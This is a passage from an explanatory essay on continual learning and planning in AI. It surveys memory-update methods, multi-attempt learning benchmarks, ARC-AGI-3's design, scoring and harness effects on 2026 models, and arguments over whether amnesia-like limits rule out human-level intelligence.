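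Newer methods for language models try to change less of the network, or to change it more gently. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory slots to a model and updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training on the same facts.

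Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model's in-context learning to train its weights. They gave the model a worked example in its context, then trained it to respond the same way without the example. Because the model learned from its own responses, it forgot less than with ordinary training and could learn several skills in sequence. Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes about a passage and train on them. After this training, it could answer 47% of questions without seeing the passage, up from about 33%. But as it studied more passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

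Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, is a more radical proposal. An ordinary language model learns at two speeds, immediately in its context and very occasionally in its weights. Behrouz and colleagues treat a model as a set of learning problems, one inside another, each with its own rate of updating, and add speeds in between. One block of weights might change every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand, so a passing detail affects only the fast blocks while a lasting pattern also reaches the slow ones. This extends the idea of complementary learning systems from two speeds to many.

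Hope, a model built on this principle with 1.3 billion weights, averaged about 57% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with about 52% for a standard network of the same size. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory as it reads, scored within half a point of Hope. Hope was also better at finding details in long texts. These results are promising, but the model was very small by current standards, and good scores on such tests don't show that a system would remember what a client told it months earlier.

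### Whether a model can learn a job

Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, rather than because of raw intelligence. He doesn't think developers can supply this by training a model on each part of a job, since his editors got good without anyone designing a practice course for every subtask. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He also expects such a system to have an advantage no employee has, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

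In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel discusses companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But training could still be useful to models that learn on the job. Employers pay for training courses even though their staff can learn as they work, because nobody wants a surgeon or a pilot to start from nothing. Patel is right, though, that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and a system that did would be learning very differently from an employee.

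David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a related case from reinforcement learning. They argue that AI has nearly used up the most valuable human data and that further progress will come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short conversations. A health agent, for example, could track someone's sleep and activity through a watch and learn over several months which advice helped. According to Sequoia Capital's page, Sutton thinks the learning can never stop because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating.

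Silver and Sutton's example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that machines can learn beyond human examples, but it only weakly suggests that they can learn an office job. A proof checker gives reliable feedback immediately and with little computation, while the editor may get one vague remark a day from a boss who is sometimes wrong.

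Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for memory storage, and they regard using a long context window instead as a contortion. Khoja and Hiscott add that this approach isn't practical over weeks or months. They also quote a more relaxed view from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that "models learn within the context" and that developers might train them to do this better, or update the weights during a session.

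In *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Patel that models would transform the economy even if they never gained this ability, because people would build around what the models can do. That may well be true, but it is a claim about usefulness, and a technology can be useful without being intelligent, as steam engines were in factories. To show that notes and context are enough for human-level learning, one would need a system that uses them and improves with experience as much as people do. If such a system existed, calling its method a contortion would describe how it learns without showing that it learns badly, since people also rely on notebooks and calendars.

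### Tests over many attempts

A system that scores well at the end of a long test may have learned during it, or may have been good from the start. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by running each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once without:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

If a system averages 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. Asawa and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2026 on six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and the database with obscure labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window. When it kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context beats specialised memory systems, though with GPT-5.4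 a system that retrieved relevant memories did just as well, gaining 20.2% compared with 20.1% for plain context. Gains also varied a lot between tasks, with models learning quickly in sales forecasting and almost nothing in a task about disease studies with misleading correlations. None of the systems updated its weights, and the results include no human scores, so it is unclear whether a 25% gain is large or small.

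The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to an employee's work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. In one series, a chip team asks for a comparison of two versions of a processor design, then a diagnosis of a faulty counter, a set of repairs, a security review and a notice to customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback. It passed the first assignment in 86% of the series but completed all five in only 23%.

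That drop is weak evidence of a failure to build on experience. A system that had a 75% chance of passing each assignment, and learned nothing, would complete 24% of the series. To pass an assignment, the work must also meet all of its roughly 27 criteria. If the automated grader wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred, it would reject about a quarter of perfect submissions. The benchmark's designers note that measuring how much the agent had learned from other series would require resetting its memory before each one. The main results include no human scores, and neither do the published results for *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which simulates a trainee's first days at work. The best model listed there succeeded 35% of the time.

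Li and colleagues did test people, using 20 text games they wrote with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players went through each game five or ten times. Between 21 and 30 college students played each one, without AI or code. In the scores below, 100 is the best known result, and improvement is the difference between a player's scores on early and late attempts.

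| Player | Peak score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peak scores than any agent. But the top row combines the highest scorers from 20 different games, picked out afterwards, rather than describing one person, while each agent's figure is an average over three runs. The leading agents' peak scores were nearly twice the average student's, and they improved more than twice as much. Some of their lead in peak score doesn't come from learning, since Opus 5 beat the average student even without memory.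 The gap in improvement is better evidence of learning, because Opus 5 didn't improve at all without memory.

Agents repeated themselves more than the best students did. They followed a bad attempt with a new personal best 22% of the time, compared with 33% for those students, although the human figure comes from only 39 bad attempts. Some agents also learned things that were too specific. When the characters and objects changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as when nothing changed, while Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh.

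Epoch AI uses a board game that takes longer to learn, Earthborne Rangers, in which players explore a wilderness. An experienced player needs two to four hours for the part that Epoch AI uses. A model plays ten times, taking notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed long enough for their results to count. The best of them reached all 21 objectives. In early experiments, models hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average done better than the median person and have occasionally matched the best one. These models played under a slightly harder rule, because Epoch AI had by then banned a powerful card that the best human player had used.

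To measure how much models learn, Epoch AI compares their scores after ten playthroughs with their scores after two. When outside auditors reviewed the benchmark in July, the extra practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from it in one setting, and other leading models two or three. All the improvement came through context and notes, because the models' weights were fixed. These results are the beginning of a trend, which was missing in 2025 when *Continual Learning* could argue that nobody could forecast progress in an ability that had shown none.

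The sample is small and unusual, with thirteen people from the designers' own networks, some of whom already had experience with the game. Ten playthroughs also take an experienced person only 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work, while Patel's editor will have worked about 1,000 hours after six months.

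## ARC-AGI-3, a test of planning and learning in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize for short), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026 after paying members of the public to play them. ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt so far to measure foresight, subgoals and learning together and to compare the results with people's.

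### Two earlier sets of puzzles

The series began with ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 alongside his theory of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

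Machines took years to come close to that. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles, by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models barely helped. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% by training their models further during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress by reasoning before they answered. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning contest entry that year solved 24%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

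ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the correct ones, repeating this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore keeps most of the games hidden and makes them unlike the public ones.

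### What a player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". The rest of the instructions cover only how to reply.

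In the game cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top-left corner. A new player knows none of this. ARC Prize lists four abilities the player needs. Exploration is pressing keys to see what happens. Modelling is using the results to form rules that predict what the next key will do. Goal-setting is noticing the pattern in the corner and guessing that it is the target. Planning and execution is choosing an order of turns and dips, and changing it when something goes wrong. Predicting the effect of a dip before making it is foresight, and a plan with several dips needs subgoals. Carrying the rules from one level to the next is continual learning over a very short period.

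The designers wanted to test reasoning without testing knowledge, so the games require players to understand only objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

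ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 (the semi-private set) to test commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the published ones for both people and machines.

### The score for a level

The score for each level compares the player's moves with a human baseline:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves in the baseline and a is the number the system made. If the human baseline is 20 moves and a system makes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous to a player that relies on trial and error. A system has to stop once it has made five times the baseline number of moves, so a completed level scores at least 4%, and an uncompleted level scores zero.

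A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level. The formula in the technical report also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the explanation beside it gives 115%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21. The score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed, and the final score is the average over all the games.

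A system that finishes all six levels in twice the human number of moves scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. These scores are close even though the first system understood the whole game but played it inefficiently, and the second understood only part of it. The total score also doesn't show which of the four abilities a system was weak in.

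The score counts only moves made in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or plans that the model tries out outside the game and drops. ARC Prize chose moves because they measure how much experience a player needs, and both people and machines can be said to have experience. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, although the score is not adjusted for what a system knew beforehand.

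### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each attended a 90-minute session and was paid between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game completed. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded a few people who rushed through the games without much effort, which probably raised the human results a little.

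Each game had about ten players, and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that most players finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are the easy ones. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

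The baseline also changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize found that luck mattered too much under this rule. In at least one level, players had to make a blind choice at the start, and a wrong guess could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. The baseline is now the median result among the players who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle results if the number of players is even.

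Suppose again that four people finish in 20, 30, 50 and 90 moves and a system takes 40. The old rule set the baseline at 30 moves, so the system would have scored 56%. The new rule sets it at 50, so the system gets the maximum of 115%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the change at only half a percentage point, presumably because models completed so few levels at the time. Neither rule counts the people who gave up, so a system that equals the new baseline has matched only the typical player who finished.

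OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. This figure is more useful than 100% for comparing a model with an ordinary person.

### Beating a level without learning the game

All the leading models scored below 1% on the hidden games in March. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The next versions of Opus and GPT also scored below 1%, with 0.18% for Opus 4.7 and 0.43% for GPT-5.5. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used coding agents to go through 160 recorded games, then checked the findings by hand.

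The most common failure was that a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by the fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions into a plan for copying the pattern. The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching key shapes as Breakout, in which the player uses a bat and ball to knock down bricks, and wasted its moves testing that theory.

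The third failure is the one most related to learning. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching spaces, but the model was now confident in its theory, so it clicked on one target after another and never recovered. In another game, it understood the first level correctly and found the second level's new rule after 227 moves, but then invented further rules that didn't exist.

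These recordings support ARC Prize's point that finishing a level is poor evidence of understanding it. People make the same mistake when a wrong theory happens to work, though ARC Prize doesn't report how often its testers did. The models also played under a handicap that ARC Prize had not fully taken into account.

### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, by far the highest for an OpenAI model up to then. OpenAI still found the score puzzlingly low, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its engineers reviewed the recordings and found two causes in the harness, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

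After every move, ARC Prize's harness deleted the private reasoning that the model had written before replying. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short comments it had made with them, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so the record reached that limit after a few dozen screens, and the model then began to lose the early part of the game, in which it had found out what the keys did.

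OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but any customer can use these settings, and ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests.

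So the earlier scores partly measured how well a model could play without remembering its own thoughts. A person who forgot everything after each key press except a list of her moves and a few brief comments would probably do badly at cd82 too. Memory loss doesn't explain every failure, though. In ka59, Opus 4.7 carried a false theory into the second level, and a better memory might only have preserved that theory in more detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also still ten points below the average tester with its memory restored.

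ARC Prize kept its harness bare so that scores would reflect the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the harness. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score had come from the researchers. Chollet argued that ordinary people manage without such help, so a generally intelligent machine should too.

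Later harnesses worked on far more games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. In effect, this requires the model to build and use a world model. The harness scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though any game that scored below 80% got a second run with the stronger model, and the better score counted. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% in August with Claude Opus 5, which scores 30% without NVIDIA's agent system. Neither result is much evidence of how these systems would do on unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public ones. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

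Unlike harnesses built for the benchmark, OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepts this distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out such harnesses but allows general settings "that are available to all API users".

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

ARC Prize has since run models in two conditions, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts the history of long games. The scores below are for the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

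| Model | Month (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is in the last column because its standard score is known to be lower. Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.09% on the same list. Most other models are far behind, including some that do well on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The harness may explain some of the gap on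 ARC-AGI-3, but the size of the gap suggests that the puzzles and the games measure different things.

Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold rise in eight weeks. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different conditions. Reaching 99.9% took improvements in both the model and its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% when it kept its reasoning, on easier games, and Astra scored 62.7% when it didn't keep its reasoning.

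ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports what happened when its staff varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra barely needed the extra reasoning. In the Standard harness, it oddly scored 35.2% with no private reasoning, twice its score with a little. This is probably because a model with no private reasoning writes its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little reasons in private and loses that reasoning. If so, where Astra reasoned mattered more than how much it reasoned, at least at the lowest reasoning settings.

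At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that a leading model, once it knew the rules of a game, generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. It reduced each screen to shorthand that recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps still to come. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three successive changes to coloured mechanisms, each a step towards a later state. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it turned games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. When ARC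 Prize's staff let Astra run code in a separate test, it wrote four small programs for a maze game with guards, to find routes, handle fighting, predict where the patrols would go and compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody had told Astra to model the game in this way, whereas Zeng and colleagues used their harness to instruct models to do so. This is good evidence of foresight and of dividing a problem into parts, although the people in the study could not write programs or even use a scratch pad.

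### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, so it compares models without their developers' memory features. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. In Astra's case, it was also cheaper and about 3.7 times as fast.

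The Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people than the standard score does. The testers in San Francisco kept their train of thought from one move to the next, and interrupting it would have revealed little about their intelligence. The standard score measures more narrowly whether a model can tell what it will need later, which is still worth knowing. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard score, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when both models keep their reasoning.

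Even Astra's September score of 62.7% in the Standard harness was probably above the average person's, although it was well short of 100% on ARC Prize's scale. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would get about 48% on the public games, and presumably the average would be lower on the hidden ones.

### Learning through files in the contest

ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle tests how much a system can do with a small model, no internet access and limited computing. In a 30-day preview in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% through informed trial and error, using a network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those first. The best entries in 2026 learned the rules of the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that used a few moves at a time to test ideas about a game and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected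 ideas and reusable scripts. They scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Tufa Labs won on the fully private games with 72.56%.

Contestants build these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the results don't show the general intelligence that ARC Prize wants to measure. They do bear on the dispute about notes and weights, because a file of rules was evidently enough to learn from in a game of this length. The entry that won the contest's paper prize, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, kept a complete history of what the model saw and did and let the model search it with code. Li and colleagues had likewise found that complete records worked slightly better than condensed lessons in their text games. A person who plays for eight minutes can remember most of what happened, so she hardly needs to choose between the two.

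### What a score of 100% leaves out

Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. Halving a system's moves from four times the baseline to twice the baseline raises its score from 6% to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%. Most of the rise from March to September probably came from finishing more levels rather than from this effect, because ARC Prize found that leading models tended either to miss the point of a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

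The score counts only moves, which is a more serious problem for the claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people. The testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, but nothing for saving moves. It was often more sensible for them to press five keys and see what happened than to think for two minutes about which one to press. A model can think at length between moves without lowering its score. People paid to save moves might well have needed fewer. The score also leaves out money. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra did need less interaction with the game, but that may be partly because the testers had more reason to save time than moves.

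Outsiders can't tell how much relevant practice a commercial model has had. Developers had known the format since the 2025 preview, and one of them could have used a model to generate thousands of similar games for training, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such training but doesn't eliminate it. ARC Prize's account gives no sign that OpenAI trained Astra this way.

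ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. It says the games have a limited format, fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the real world's complexity. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a system could plan perfectly in these games without being good at estimating risks. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will require players to come up with new ideas. It hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

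ARC-AGI-3 is also a limited test of goal-setting. Players have to work out the goal, but a designer has already chosen it, and the level ends when they reach it, which confirms that they found the right one. A shop owner who decides she needs a second supplier has to choose the goal herself, and she gets no such confirmation that it was the right choice.

ARC-AGI-3 tests continual learning least of all. A player has to remember a game's rules for only a few minutes, through six or more levels, and nothing learned in one game is meant to help with the next. The benchmark does not retest players later, so forgetting each game after finishing it would not lower their score.

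## Does lacking one of these abilities rule out human-level intelligence?

Many people would say that a system which forgot each game as soon as it finished was below human level, even if it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Their argument has two premises:

1. Human-level intelligence requires continual learning.
2. This system is incapable of continual learning.

If human-level intelligence requires a certain ability and a system lacks it, the system is not at human level. People make this argument about foresight and subgoals, and Bouchard makes it about hierarchical planning and continual learning, two of the six problems that Bouchard thinks researchers must solve before AGI can exist. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

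The first premise is hard to assess because "requires" has several meanings. Continual learning might be part of what intelligence is, as having three sides is part of what a triangle is. It might be a means of getting the results that people get, as a ladder is a means of reaching a high shelf when no tall person is there to help. Or it might be evidence that a system's intelligence is general, as a steady income, which banks require for a mortgage, is evidence that the borrower will repay.

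### Intelligent people with amnesia

Hardly anyone believes that H.M. stopped being intelligent when he lost most of his hippocampus, as he would have if continual learning were part of intelligence. A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, compares language models to people with the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

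People can lose much of their ability to plan, too. In 1991 the psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe damage who did well on IQ tests but couldn't organise a shopping trip. When sent out with a short list of errands, the patients worked inefficiently, broke the rules of the exercise and left errands undone.

H.M. had been learning for 27 years before his operation, but counting that learning changes the requirement from learning now to having learned in the past. A language model with fixed weights also meets that requirement.

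Another reply is that people with amnesia never completely lose lasting learning. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember what they had done that day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read and picked up a fairly normal stock of facts. So people can get an education with a very poor memory for events, though these three retained what they learned in class. Someone who had never retained anything would have no language, and it is hard to see how she could be intelligent. Intelligence probably requires some lasting learning at some time, but this is a much weaker claim than the first premise.

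If "human-level" means matching a healthy adult in every mental ability, amnesia is not a counterexample, since H.M. didn't meet that standard. But the premise is then true by definition, and recognising faces or hearing when a note is out of tune would be just as necessary for human-level intelligence.

The best reply is that H.M. managed because other people remembered things for him. If a whole species had his amnesia from birth, nobody could do that. Parents couldn't remember which berries had made them ill, nobody could pass on a craft, and the species would probably die out before it invented anything.

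This is a good argument that a society has to retain what its members find out. It doesn't show that every member must do so, or that the knowledge has to be in anyone's head. People already keep much of what they know in libraries, laws and tools, and a surgeon relies on thousands of findings that she didn't make. A population of language models with shared files would also differ from a population of H.M.s, because H.M. could forget that he had notes, whereas a harness puts the notes in front of the model. It is unknown whether such a population of models could run its own affairs for years.

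### Other ways to get the same results

If an ability matters only as a means to an end, a machine can use another means instead. For example, fast search can replace subgoals on small problems, but not on large ones. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs about half a second to check all 531,441 plans of 12 steps with three choices at each step. It would need six and a half years for plans of 30 steps, and about 385,000 years for plans of 40.

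Substitutes for continual learning have similar limits. Learning in advance is enough for the logo designer's job, but the video editor's job requires a system to retain the boss's corrections, either in its weights or in notes. Foresight is easier to do without when mistakes do little harm and the system can try again. The premise is therefore true of some work but not all, and anyone who defines AGI by results has to specify which work counts.

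### How much one failure counts

The first premise is most defensible when it treats an ability as evidence of human-level intelligence. If a system learns an unfamiliar task, observers have a reason to think that its other skills don't come only from its developers' preparation. If the system can't learn, they may still suspect that preparation explains those skills.

How much a failed test should lower our estimate that a system is generally intelligent depends on what else we know about the system. Suppose an examiner thinks a system is as likely as not to be generally intelligent. She gives it a memory test that 90% of generally intelligent systems would pass and 90% of other systems would fail. If it fails, the probability that it is generally intelligent drops from 50% to 10%. But suppose the system has an unusual design, and 60% of generally intelligent systems with that design would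 fail the test, along with 90% of the others. Then the same failure lowers the probability only to 40%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think AI systems will usually have unusual designs in this sense. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions that might not fool a machine, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. So neither a bizarre failure at one task nor success on an IQ test is good evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

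Their argument works better for the strawberry example than for memory. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments a system can handle. A system that misreads a few odd pictures can still achieve most of its goals, but one that forgets everything overnight will have trouble with almost any job that lasts more than a day.

### Whether the ability is missing

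In the text games that Li and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 5 improved only when its harness gave it a memory of earlier attempts. So, at least for those games, the second premise, that the model lacks the ability, was true only of the model without its harness.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls it a detail whether a system keeps memories in its weights or on a scratchpad. He cares about whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. He also says that simply writing things down has worked far better than people would have guessed two years earlier.

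A sceptic can reply that the engineers who wrote the harness supplied the ability. This objection is serious if the harness was built for one task. It is weaker if the harness just saves the notes the model writes, because selecting what to keep is a large part of learning from experience.

An AI system often has an ability but is worse at it than people are. The published tests are too short to show whether current systems improve as much over six months in an office as a new employee does.

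Some versions of the argument seem convincing only because their premises refer to different abilities. Human-level intelligence plausibly requires some lasting learning, and most models' weights don't change while they are in use. But these premises rule out human-level intelligence in those models only if it requires weights that change during use, and neither amnesia nor the needs of a society supports that requirement.

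### Whether having all three is enough

A system can match people in foresight, subgoals and continual learning on one kind of task without reaching human level. For example, it might plan and learn as well as people in grid games but be unable to follow a conversation. Whether matching people in these abilities is enough for human-level intelligence therefore depends on which tasks are included.

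Suppose instead that a system must match people at these three abilities in everything they do. It would have to plan a course of treatment as well as a doctor, and learn to calm a toddler as quickly as a new parent. That takes medical knowledge, perception and an understanding of other people, so a system that could do it would already have nearly every other human ability. Inferring human-level intelligence from the three abilities would then be sound, but it would save little testing, because checking them would mean checking almost all the others. In practice, people test a system on some tasks and guess about the rest.

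### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in the Stratechery interview, saying the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

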